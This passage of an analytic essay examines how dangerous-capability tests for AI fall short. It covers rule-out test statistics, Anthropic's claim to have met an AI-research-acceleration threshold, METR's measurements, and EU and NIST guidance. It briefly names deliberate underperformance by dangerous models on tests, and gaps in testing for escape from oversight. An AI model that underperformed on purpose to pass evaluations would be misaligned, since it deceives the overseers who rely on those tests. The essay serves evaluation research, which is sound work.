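The failing result is reassuring in the first row but much less so in the second. Nobody knows which row a new model belongs to, and the chance that it belongs to the second presumably rises with each generation.

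A fail is also much weaker evidence of safety if many dangerous models fail the test. If poor prompting or deliberate underperformance causes half of the dangerous models that would otherwise pass to fail, the likelihood ratio of a fail rises from 0.083 to 0.875. A fail then lowers a 50 percent chance that a model is dangerous only to 47 percent.

Rule-out tests also stop being useful when every strong model does well on them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Given the possible harm, that was a reasonable response to a positive result on a test with many false alarms, but the companies still did not know how dangerous the models were. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", in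 which acting early risks entrenching measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed.

### The missing inputs

Rouse and colleagues could estimate every number in their calculation from past births, but a comparable analysis of an AI threshold would be missing data for almost every number.

| Input | Fetal weight | Dangerous AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | National birth records | No population of comparable models |
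| Error of the test | Measured against the scale in thousands of births | Seldom measured, for lack of a criterion |
| Chance of harm if the condition is present | Estimated from hospital records | Expert judgment |
| Effect of acting | A planned caesarean rules out shoulder dystocia | Safeguards of uncertain strength |
| Cost of a false alarm | Known risks and price of surgery | Known in part to the developer |

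The first two rows matter most, because without them nobody can turn a test result into a probability. Developers can still reason about AI thresholds by varying the inputs, as Rouse and colleagues did. But their uncertain inputs varied by a factor of about five, and the conclusion did not change. If experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by a factor of 1,000, developers using the same method may find that they should release a model under some estimates and withhold it under others.

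People can also come to treat the obstetric numbers as more certain than they were. NHS Scotland's *Shoulder dystocia* (2026), a guideline for hospital staff, still says that it takes 2,345 caesareans to prevent one injury. That figure is 30 years old and depends on the assumed threshold, error rates and base rate.

### A threshold met before anyone observed it

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, out of concern that models could improve faster than people can test them or build safeguards. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

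Five days earlier, METR had published its own measurements in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of work with internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures, which come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

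| METR's analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate (95% interval) | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Suppose a policy set its trigger at a doubling. Based on the main interval alone, there would be a roughly 40 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. An early warning at 1.5 would almost certainly have gone off. But the third row would put the speed below 1.5, and METR could not tell which reading was right. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

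The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its speed. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had played a part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

With a measurement this rough, there is a good case for acting on expectations. If progress has doubled in speed, a company that waits six months for clearer evidence will make what used to be a year's progress while it waits. But Anthropic's projection relies on its own view of models that nobody outside the company has tested, so outsiders will struggle to tell later whether it judged the threshold met too early or too late. A share offering is also an awkward place for such a statement, since rapid progress is a warning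 to some readers and good news to investors.

In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and its framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These positions are compatible because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low.

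Outsiders can only partly check METR's conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to share its highest-level conclusions, and it says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues published tests of publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research. That kind of evidence is easier to share, but it comes only after a model's release.

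Anthropic has also been changing its policy, which it describes as voluntary. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July 2026 version is the ninth since 2023 and the fifth that year. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, welcomed the regular risk reports introduced in the February version, but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI also thought it better for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice.

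### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks agree to run evaluations that are reproducible, sound within the test and informative about behaviour outside it. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that the tests did not bring out the model's full capabilities or that those capabilities will later improve. The Code does not specify the size of that margin.

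The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under it, organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed it, and include measures of uncertainty with performance tests. This advice is sensible, but neither document can supply the missing base rates and error rates.

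Widely used benchmarks would not be enough to meet the European requirements. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make up facts, and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could escape human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, the last of which is close to what Anthropic's threshold covers. The count left out programming benchmarks and developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities, so it overstates the gap in practice.
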